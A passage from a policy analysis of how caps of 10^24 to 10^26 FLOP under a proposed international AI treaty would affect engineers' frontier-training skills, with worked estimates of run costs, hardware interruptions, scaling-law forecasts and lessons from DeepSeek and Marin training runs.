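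Survey evidence suggests that people who supervise AI often do the easier part of the work. Communications of the ACM describes a 2025 survey by Microsoft Research and a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, in which office workers reported leaving the problem-solving to AI and concentrating on gathering and combining its answers. An engineer who works like that for years could lose the ability to tell when an agent is wrong. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants' performance dropped by about 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task it could not do. They followed confident wrong answers that they lacked the expertise to catch. *Borrowed expertise* argues that the people who direct AI well mostly built their judgement before they had AI. Today's agents make fewer of those mistakes than the model in the experiment did, which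 reduces the damage but also gives supervisors fewer errors to learn from.

Loss of coding skill would slow a breakout only if the state also lost its AI agents or needed something they could not do. A model does not degrade in storage, so a state with its own copy of a strong one could leave most of the programming to it after ten years, at least on familiar hardware. A state that had been renting a foreign company's model could lose access on the day it broke the agreement, and its engineers would then have to write code by hand for the first time in years.

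### A pause trains no successors

Even engineers who forget nothing eventually leave the field, and a ban makes it hard to replace them. If the core group numbers 150, the upper end of David Luan's estimate, and 10% leave each year (an invented rate), about 109 would remain after three years and 52 after ten. A government could call back some of those who left, but they would have had even less relevant practice than those who stayed.

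Reading alone cannot teach newcomers everything the old group knew. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, defines tacit knowledge as practical insight that is hard to write down and that people acquire mainly by repeatedly watching things succeed and fail. In the paper's economic model, novices do routine tasks beside experts. When a novice becomes an expert, their skill equals that of the best expert they worked with, or the quality of their own best idea if that is higher. As machines take over routine tasks, fewer novices work beside experts. If this goes far enough in the model, tacit knowledge gradually erodes and growth stops. Ide roughly estimates that automating 30% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in American output per person by about 0.35 percentage points.

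That number describes a whole economy and doesn't directly apply to frontier training, but the mechanism does. Under a cap, a junior engineer could work beside a veteran of frontier runs every day without ever seeing such a run. They could hear about old failures, study the logs and work on approved smaller runs, but they couldn't watch the veteran make an expensive decision and then find out whether it was right. American nuclear weapons laboratories have worried about the same problem since they stopped explosive testing.

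AI may be reducing the supply of juniors anyway. Brookings cites a study of 65 million workers at 280,000 companies, which found that companies that adopted generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring while senior employment hardly changed. The study covers the economy in general, so the leading AI laboratories may differ. In Ide's model, AI assistants recover part of the loss by giving people some of the expertise they failed to pick up early in their careers, but they also weaken novices' reasons to learn by doing.

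The lack of successors becomes more serious the longer the ban lasts. An engineer who is 30 when it begins will be 40 after a decade, and a government could still recruit them. After 35 years, most people who had worked on a frontier run would be retired or close to it. The government would then have to rely on records, whatever AI models it had kept, and younger engineers who had never worked on a run above the legal limit.

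## How the height of the cap sets the amount of lawful practice

How much those younger engineers would miss depends on where negotiators set the limit. MIRI's draft puts it at 10^24 FLOP. Two existing laws use higher thresholds, though they regulate large models rather than ban them. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 does so above 10^26. Negotiators who wanted a familiar number might well borrow one of these.

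### What fits under each cap

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a billion chip-seconds, or about 11,600 chip-days, so 1,000 chips finish it in about 12 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost at around a million dollars. The other rows below scale chip time and cost in proportion to FLOP. The chip counts are examples, and twice as many chips would take half as long.

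| Size of run | H100s and time | Rough cost | Known models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 for 12 days | $1 million | The largest Olmo 3 model, just about |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 for 23 days | $10 million | Also DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and the largest K2 model; DeepSeek-V4 is borderline |
| 10^26 FLOP | 25,000 for 46 days | $100 million | Also Meta's largest Llama 3 model and most of the Claude models released in 2026 |
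| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 for 58 days | $500 million | Also xAI's Grok 4 |

These costs cover chip rental for one successful run, without salaries or failed attempts. They are roughly in line with one of the few figures a leading company has given. According to a note that Willison quotes, Anthropic told the business-school professor Ethan Mollick that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 took less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

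Grok 4 had the largest training run on public record, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, though larger runs may exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows the compute used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run would now be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

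Anthropic's recent disclosure suggests that some of the best models are much smaller than this. On 4 December its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some took far less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that these include models that advanced the frontier. Responding to the news in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), forum commenter Vladimir Nesov suggests that the top models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions that used more. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next big run.

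A cap of 10^26 would have permitted most of what one leading developer released in 2026. It would limit only the largest runs, and most frontier engineers could continue working much as before.

### How many failures a team would meet

According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the largest model's training stopped unexpectedly 419 times over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, mostly because of hardware. That is about one interruption for every 2,100 chip-days.

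| Run | Expected interruptions | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips | 5 | 2 days |
| 10^25 FLOP on 5,000 chips | 55 | 10 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 chips | 550 | 2 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips | 2,700 | 30 minutes |

A team that loses a machine every two days can almost manage recovery by hand. A larger run that loses one every half hour needs software that can swap out the bad machine and resume within minutes, because a restart that takes 30 minutes would leave no time for training.

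Software handled most problems at Meta too, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. At that rate, a team would see about one such case in every 25 runs of 10^24 FLOP, while a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would produce about 20. Three events are far too few for a reliable rate, but an engineer under a low cap could apparently go years without seeing a hardware failure that the automatic tools can't handle.

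The absolute counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit ones assumed here, so a team that did the same would need at least twice the chip time and would see at least twice the interruptions. A newer chip that does the work of three H100s and breaks down no more often would cut the count by two thirds. The ratio between runs is more reliable. On the same hardware and software, a run the size of Grok 4's would have about 500 times as many interruptions as the largest run under MIRI's cap.

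Loss spikes can be frequent even in runs too small to expect many hardware failures. The K2 model with 7 billion weights needed 43 rollbacks in a run of roughly 10^24 FLOP, while Meta's rate would predict only about five hardware interruptions. So a cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave engineers plenty of practice with unstable training but very little with failing machines.

A FLOP cap also doesn't limit how many chips a run can use. A company that still had 100,000 H100s could use them all on a 10^24 FLOP run and finish in under three hours. This would be a wasteful way to train a model, but the engineers could practice launching a very wide job and keeping it synchronized every month. The MIRI draft would make such a drill hard to arrange, because it requires approval for anything above 10^22 FLOP, which the same cluster would reach in 100 seconds. A treaty with a cap but no approval system would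 allow it.

### Why most research would stay lawful

A cap on single runs does not limit how many runs a company may do. The 100,000 chips in that example could complete eight runs of 10^24 FLOP every day. Larger caps also leave room for many runs. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, 23 times a month.

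Laboratories spend most of their research compute on experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, mostly for research and development, and that only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Some of those runs must have been large, so a cap would prohibit a few of them, but most experiments are much smaller than the model they inform.

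Anthropic's spending also suggests that final runs are a small part of what the company does with its chips. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10^26 run at $100 million would be about 1% of that, and a 10^24 run would cost as much as the company spends in 15 minutes. Much of the $10 billion pays for serving customers, so these numbers don't show how much goes to experiments.

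Researchers could therefore keep choosing data, comparing architectures and testing ways to update the weights under any of the three caps. They would lose the final step, in which a team commits a large cluster for months to a training run based on the results. They might also have more time for the earlier steps. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says Anthropic sees two problems with limits on pretraining: laboratories would have a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

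MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to close this gap, and Dean and Larsen's limit on capabilities compute would also cover experiments. Either approach requires a way to see how a company divides its chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the three measures the company now publishes, and a treaty could require the same from every laboratory.

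### How better methods raise what a cap permits

If researchers keep improving their methods, the same number of FLOP buys a better model each year. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor g every year. After t years, a run of C FLOP does what would have taken

C × g^t

FLOP with the methods of the first day. With g at 3, a 10^24 run after two years is worth 9 × 10^24.

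The older estimate is a threefold gain per year, which Scher and colleagues use to justify restricting research. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates from separate sources, all implying that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. Newer work has widened the range in both directions. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the total at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and notes that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates almost tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year.

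How long a cap stays effective depends heavily on the rate. The table shows, for each rate, how many years would pass before a capped run could match a 5 × 10^26 run that used the methods available when the cap began.

| Yearly gain | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 13.2 years | 8.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 3.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
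| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.0 years | 0.4 years |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's high estimate measures how little compute later models need to match a capability score that an earlier model has already reached. If the first model to reach that score used compute wastefully, the next ones look like a huge advance. The low estimate leaves out improvements in data, which seem to matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public data and published recipe from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes 3.7 times.

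Their runs went up to only 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap, so the split could be different for large models. Some improvements barely help a small model but help a large one a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design reduces the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP and by 75% at 10^25. Researchers under a low cap could overlook such a design, or adopt one that works well in their tests but less well at full scale. Either would slow progress under the cap and leave a breakout team with methods it had never tried at scale.

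OpenAI's own data has added to the worry that methods are improving faster. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a possible basis for shared limits. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

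The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the sudden drop came about because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute all at once. If so, the steep part of the line will not last, and some of it comes from bigger runs, which a cap would forbid. The measure also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that the record shows hardly any gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

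We therefore can't get a value for g from the OpenAI record. Anthropic's disclosure is more direct evidence that methods matter, since the company has kept advancing the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP. A rate of three a year now looks like a cautious planning figure for a world without research restrictions, and ten is plausible.

Better training methods don't increase the practice a cap allows. A 10^24 FLOP run still needs about 11,600 chip-days and has about five interruptions, however good the resulting model is. But better methods reduce how much large-scale skill a defector needs. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a state could match Grok 4 after three years with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On 100,000 chips, that run would take two days and have around 100 interruptions, compared with 58 days and 2,700 interruptions without the efficiency gains. Returning to the old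 frontier would therefore get easier each year, even if the state's engineers had become no better at running very large clusters. To go far beyond that frontier, the state would still need a very large run.

### The dispute over the right height

MIRI argues for a cap of 10^24 because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligent system, or one that can do AI research on its own. Scaling laws can't supply that figure, because they assume fixed methods and data, and because they predict a model's loss, which nobody can reliably translate into a dangerous ability. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when it is sensible to brake hard. It also allowed for methods improving in the one or two years before any agreement took effect.

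MIRI concedes that a low cap is harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less conspicuous than one of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000, but it chose not to give this difficulty much weight. One reader of MIRI's post argued that if superintelligence turned out to need only 10^20 FLOP, about 28 hours on a single H100, no inspector could enforce a cap that low, so the plan should not depend on such a cap.

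Another reader objected that politicians might dismiss 10^24 because it is far below what current laws treat as frontier AI or a systemic risk. The same reader suspected that lawmakers had picked their thresholds for political feasibility, and MIRI agreed. Anthropic has since moved towards the lower legal threshold. IT之家 reports that since June the company has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers, partly because 10^26 misses some capable models. This recommendation is about whom to regulate, so it lends little support to a ban at the same level.

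The economic objection to a low cap is stronger. Runs up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP have already happened without a catastrophe, and a cap of 10^24 would give up many models that are probably safe. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A cap of 10^25 would stop nearly all of those not yet trained when it took effect, and a cap of 10^24 would also stop many smaller ones.

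Given the past year's evidence, MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP looks less extreme than it did in 2025. Even if training efficiency improves only threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 then, which is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Anyone who accepts that the world should stay clearly below the current frontier would struggle to justify a much higher cap, unless the treaty also stops research. Someone who thinks the current frontier is safe and only the next jump is dangerous could reasonably defend 10^26.

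### What engineers would keep under each cap

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would preserve the skills of a good open-model laboratory of about 2024. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found that most of the large models with published weights were trained with between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Engineers could prepare trillions of tokens, divide a model across many servers, deal with loss spikes and evaluate the result. They would get little practice with frequent hardware failure or with costly decisions. At MIRI's price, a lost day costs about $86,000 on 1,000 chips and $8.6 million on 100,000. Under MIRI's whitelist, most of the engineers' methods would also stay fixed.

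A cap at 10^25 would affect laboratories differently. DeepSeek-V4 took about that much compute, so DeepSeek's engineers could keep working at roughly the largest scale the company has described. The American companies that have trained above 10^26 would have to shrink their largest runs by a factor of ten or more. The trailing side would stay in full practice while the leading side slowly lost some of its own, and the leading side's negotiators might object to that more than to a cap that reduced practice on both sides.

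A cap of 10^26 FLOP would keep almost every frontier skill current. The largest run it allows would still be interrupted hundreds of times and put about $2 million a day at risk. Engineers would mainly lose experience with running one job on 100,000 chips or more, though some could get a little of it from short runs that use that many chips at once.

A lower cap also means that a breakout team would have to make a much larger jump. Before any ban, frontier training runs grew fivefold a year, so engineers met the problems of each new size one at a time. At that rate, a run the size of Grok 4's is one year of growth away from a cap of 10^26, about two and a half years from 10^25, and nearly four from 10^24. A state breaking out from the lowest cap would have to cover nearly four years of growth in a single step, or spend part of its breakout time on runs of intermediate size.

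## Training small models

A team would plan that jump with small training runs, as laboratories already do for every large run. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. A run of that size costs about $10,000 at MIRI's prices, so a team can try hundreds of small models for the price of a large one.

Planning a large run usually goes like this:

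1. Train a few dozen small models of different sizes on different amounts of data and record the final loss of each.
2. Fit a formula, called a scaling law, to those losses.
3. Use the formula to choose the size of the large model and the amount of data, and to predict its loss.
4. Convert the small models' best settings into settings for the large one.
5. Try any risky changes on a medium-sized model before the launch.

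### Extending the curve

The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data. Researchers estimate the five constants from their small runs. In the Chinchilla study, E was 1.69, A was 406.4, B was 410.7, α was 0.34 and β was 0.28.

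Suppose a team has trained a model with 10^21 FLOP and wants to predict the loss of one trained with 1,000 times as much compute. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so if the team scales the model and the data equally, each grows by a factor of √1,000, or 31.6. That multiplies the weights term by 31.6^−0.34, which is 0.31, and the data term by 31.6^−0.28, which is 0.38. The small model's loss was 1.69 + 0.25 + 0.40 = 2.34, and the formula predicts 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92 for the large one. The same calculation works for another factor of 1,000.

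| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.34 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.92 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.77 |

A state breaking out of the cap might want 10^27 FLOP, which is probably close to the size of today's largest runs. The curve is much flatter there, so small errors matter more. With these constants, a 0.2% forecast error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about 9% at 10^23 FLOP and about 35% at 10^27.

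### How well the forecasts hold up

Some of the best recent evidence for this method comes from Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its plans and training logs. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a family of models trained with between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Before training the largest model, the team published a forecast of its loss based on runs with 300 times less compute. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a similar test on a mixture-of-experts model, in which the final loss was lower than the predicted 2.252.

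Both runs used a tenth of the compute that MIRI's cap allows, so a team under the cap could repeat the whole exercise and then forecast a 10^24 run from 10^21 runs. A cap would therefore largely preserve forecasting skills. But the team could not test whether its curve held above 10^24, and past curves have been wrong outside the range that researchers had tested.

The best-known case is a scaling law from 2020, which advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models and little into more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites later work that attributes this mistaken advice partly to the small size of the models behind it. Following the advice wasted little compute at the model sizes tested for the 2020 law, but the waste grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it still stays below a factor of ten over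 much of the range that developers use today.

The choice of small runs can also spoil a forecast. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine the common practice of giving every small model the same number of tokens per weight. If that number is k, then D = kN. When α and β are nearly equal, the formula shrinks to roughly:

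L = E + (A + B / k^α) / N^α

The small runs then determine the sum in the brackets but give little idea of how it divides between A and B. This does no harm if the large model uses the same ratio of tokens to weights, but developers now use far more than Chinchilla's 20 or so tokens per weight. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens for each weight it uses at a time, and DeepSeek-V4 on about 670. A team that had tested only one ratio could badly misjudge such a run.

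Standard statistics may not show the team how uncertain its forecast is either. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, shows in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when a forecast goes beyond the compute range of the data.

Small runs can also mislead a team about methods. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same advantage at every size, so small tests are often good enough. But their models had fewer than 30 million weights, so they had to extrapolate to estimate frontier effects. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also holds that progress in algorithms has so far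 largely favoured large scale. If so, engineers who only train small models could easily overlook the methods a breakout run would need most.

### Carrying settings to a larger model

The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one. Each neuron adds up weighted signals from all n neurons in the previous layer. If a training step moves every weight by η in a helpful direction, the neuron's output changes by about n × η, so doubling the width of the previous layer doubles the effect of each step.

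Maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for this. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022) gives the rules for Adam, a common method of updating weights. When the width grows by some factor, the engineer divides the hidden layers' learning rate by that factor. Going from a width of 256 to 8,192 is a factor of 32, so a rate of 0.0032 on the small model becomes 0.0001 on the large one. The engineer also rescales the starting values of the weights.

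*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) summarises the original results, in which settings from a model with 40 million weights worked on one with 6.7 billion. Finding those settings took only 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. But the paper adds that architecture, batch size and length of training may not carry over.

Later work has confirmed those limits and removed some. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that the best settings for a short run are not the best for a longer one, and gave ways to adjust them. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a 12-layer image model worked on wider models of similar depth but not on a much deeper one. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) extended the method to models that grow in both width and depth, and to Muon, a newer update rule. Its tests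 used about 300 million tokens per model, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4 trained on.

Real models also grow in ways that μP was not designed to handle. The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* has the same main width and number of layers (61) as DeepSeek-V3. Its extra size comes from having more and larger experts. It also trained on more than twice as much text, in larger batches.

Laboratories' own rules of thumb also transfer poorly from one training recipe to another. The K2 engineers' square-root rule would cut the learning rate almost in half between the smaller and larger DeepSeek-V4 models, but DeepSeek cut it by only about a quarter. Both choices may be right for their own recipes. Knowing which rule suits which recipe takes experience, and training small models is a good way to get it.

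### Making a small model fail like a large one

Researchers first noticed some training instabilities in large models that used the same settings as stable small ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Wortsman and colleagues studied these problems with less compute by raising the learning rate until small models became unstable too. One of the failures they reproduced occurs in the attention layers, where the scores for how relevant each token is to the others can grow out of control. The remedies that large laboratories had used also worked on the small models. In two cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it happened from how internal values grew with model size.

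DeepSeek later found a different problem in a small model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the engineers wanted to do most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is faster but involves more rounding. They tried a simple scheme in which each block of 128 by 128 values shares one scaling factor. When they used it for the error signals that pass backwards through the network, a model with 16 billion weights became unstable and failed to train.

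That test covered about 300 billion tokens. If the model used about 2.4 billion weights for each token, as an earlier DeepSeek model of the same size did, the test took roughly 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the draft treaty would allow it without approval. The engineers switched to a finer scheme and compared it with 16-bit training on two models. The larger had 230 billion weights and took around 10^23 FLOP to train. The losses stayed within 0.25% of each other, and DeepSeek used the finer scheme in the final run. A team under MIRI's cap could do all this preparation, though it would need approval for the larger tests.

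### Problems the small runs missed

Earlier runs didn't prevent problems in training Marin's largest dense model, which has 32 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly above MIRI's limit. Marin had used nearly the same recipe on a model with 8 billion weights without trouble, and a trial with 70 billion weights had also been stable.

The 32-billion-weight model had more loss spikes from the start. After about 56,000 steps, the engineers tightened the limit on the size of the gradients, which are used to work out how to adjust each weight. Later they also limited the size of the updates and set the software to skip suspicious ones. By step 80,000, they could no longer avoid the spikes. Rebuilding the optimiser's records of past updates helped for only a few thousand steps, and switching to the Muon optimiser also failed.

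Finally, they changed the architecture by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the values that the attention layers compare so that the scores cannot grow without limit. They kept the weights they had already trained. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

QK-Norm was already a known fix for the kind of attention failure that Wortsman and colleagues had reproduced. A deliberate stress test on a small model might have shown that Marin's recipe needed it, but Marin's engineers say the success of their ordinary 8-billion-weight run had made them overconfident. Marin ran into trouble at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of MIRI's cap, so a team under the cap could still learn the same lesson first-hand.

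The final phase of training exposed two data problems. Some questions from a mathematics benchmark had got into the training data through an old stored copy, even though the team had fixed the code that let them in. Surprisingly, the leak made the model's score much worse, because the leaked questions used a different format from the test. The team also found that its lightweight shuffling method was grouping related text together. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted suddenly while the loss on held-out text did not change. The engineers went back to step 160,000 and repeated the phase with cleaner data and a better shuffle, discarding about 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training. Both faults can occur in small models, but few people would have investigated a bad result so thoroughly in a run that cost $100.

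Two hardware changes also affected the run, though neither caused much trouble. When one of its four groups of chips became unavailable, the team had to shrink the batch to a size divisible by three. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) says that a later move to older chips required a small change to how the software saved memory.

DeepSeek's engineers ran into a hardware limit that causes larger errors as models grow. Their chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up the products of 8-bit numbers, so longer sums were less accurate. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers solved this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. An engineer can check for this problem on one chip in minutes, but only if they know it might exist.

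### DeepSeek-V3 as a test of the cap

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The main training took just under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. At $2 per chip-hour, the official training cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

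A team limited to 10^24 FLOP could train a model with the same size and architecture as DeepSeek-V3 on about 4.5 trillion tokens, which would take 17 days on the same cluster instead of 55. The model would be worse, but the engineers would have to solve nearly all the same problems to start the run. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Moving data between servers took about as long as the calculations, so the engineers wrote software that did both at once. They also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers had less than a third of the bandwidth of the links inside them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) argues that designing software around the hardware lets smaller teams compete. A shortened run would exercise these skills just as well as the full one.

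The capped team would miss 38 more days of supervising a run and the work of preparing another 10 trillion tokens. A longer run also gives late problems more time to appear. However, DeepSeek-V3's engineers never had to roll back its training, so the additional compute gave them very little practice with emergencies.

DeepSeek-V4 used three times as much compute as V3, and its training was much less stable. Experience with V3 had not given the engineers a remedy for V4's recurring spikes, so they found one by experiment. They then automated it, so that when a spike occurs, the software rolls training back a short way and turns on the remedy. Training is about 20% slower while the remedy is active.

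Size may not have caused the trouble, because DeepSeek had also changed the update rule, the attention layers and the connections between layers. But a breakout team would probably want new methods and a much larger run at the same time, so it would face the same uncertainty. A breakout from 10^24 to 10^27 would also be a thousandfold increase, compared with only a threefold increase from V3 to V4.

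### Repeating approved recipes

The whitelist that Scher and colleagues propose for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would govern nearly everything that changed between DeepSeek-V3 and V4. If the coalition had written its list when V3 came out and never extended it, DeepSeek's engineers could have kept training models like V3 for years. They would have become extremely good at it, but they would not have learned any of the new methods in a serious run.

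That would still be useful to a state that only wanted to repeat an old recipe on more chips. But repetition is easier practice, because a team that trains the same design repeatedly will already have fixed most of the design's faults. The engineers also seldom have to choose a method. The National Academies chapter on transfer warns that people do not learn when to use a procedure from exercises that specify which one to use.

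The approval system would also hinder improvised repairs. Marin's engineers tried a different update rule and then replaced part of the architecture mid-run. These repairs probably go beyond the small changes that the draft lets a developer agree on in advance. The engineers might have had to stop, apply again and wait, even though QK-Norm would almost certainly have been on the list.

The whitelist does not apply below 10^22 FLOP, and a lot of invention is possible at that size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible if each developer's total compute had been limited to what it took to train GPT-2 (2019). The original transformer experiments took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the methods needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same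 calculations more efficiently. Some of these do need a lot of chips, though. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data structures among chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s, so the draft would require that work to be done in a declared facility.

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, counted only the experiments in the original papers. The count excludes failed attempts and most of the later tests that showed whether a method worked at scale. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully.

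How far engineers fell behind would depend on the draft's separate limits on research and on how often the technical body updated the whitelist. Without the research limits, engineers could keep developing new methods below 10^22 FLOP, but they could not try them in a larger run until the technical body approved them. Yearly updates might keep engineers a year or two behind the best published ideas. If updates were rare, the approved runs would preserve increasingly outdated skills.

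### The verdict on small-model training

| Job | Up to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, with approved methods |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Partly. The team needs much less text | Largely. A run can use trillions of tokens |
| Choosing architecture and settings | Yes, where the research limits allow it | Mostly settings |
| Predicting results from smaller runs | Partly. A wrong forecast costs little | Largely, but only up to the cap |
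| Splitting a model across chips | Slightly. Few of these models need it | Largely, if the team has a big enough cluster |
| Keeping the arithmetic stable | Partly. Stress tests reproduce some failures | Largely, though some problems may appear only in larger runs |
| Recovering from hardware faults | Hardly | Slightly |
| Reinforcement learning | Only if the project includes it | Only if the project includes it |
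| Evaluation | Largely | Largely |
| Deciding when to stop or roll back | Hardly | Partly. Mistakes cost thousands of dollars rather than millions |

On the four-question test, training small models involves the same task as frontier training. Near the cap, machines can be coupled in a very similar way, though the runs are much shorter. Errors appear in many of the same ways, but their consequences are far smaller.

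The last question, whether the right people would do the work often enough, is the hardest to answer yes to. Every run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval from the coalition's technical body, and either the United States or China can veto its decisions. Companies would also have little commercial reason to train general-purpose models near the cap. The much larger models from before the agreement would still be in use, and a new 10^24 FLOP model built with old methods would usually be worse. Most of the demand would be for small, cheap or specialised models, which do not require a laboratory's best engineers. A state that wanted those engineers to practise near the cap would probably have to pay for the runs itself.

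If it did, engineers could keep most of the skills needed for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and would be as up to date as the whitelist allowed. They would still be unprepared for problems that appear only in much larger runs. Engineers who stayed below 10^22 FLOP would keep up their work on data, settings, forecasts and evaluation, but would gradually lose the ability to run a large cluster.

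## Post-training existing large models

Post-training could let those engineers work on a large cluster again, because it starts from a finished model, which can be far bigger than any the cap would let them train. The MIRI draft allows up to 10^23 FLOP for each post-training run. Fine-tuning on chosen examples works much like pretraining on less data. Reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of the recent growth in post-training, needs a more complicated system.

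### How reinforcement learning runs on a cluster

Engineers usually divide the chips into generators, which run the model to produce answers, and trainers, which update its weights. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, typically used 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 as generators and 16 as trainers. One round of their training went like this:

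1. The generators took 48 mathematics problems and wrote 16 answers to each, up to about 14,000 tokens long.
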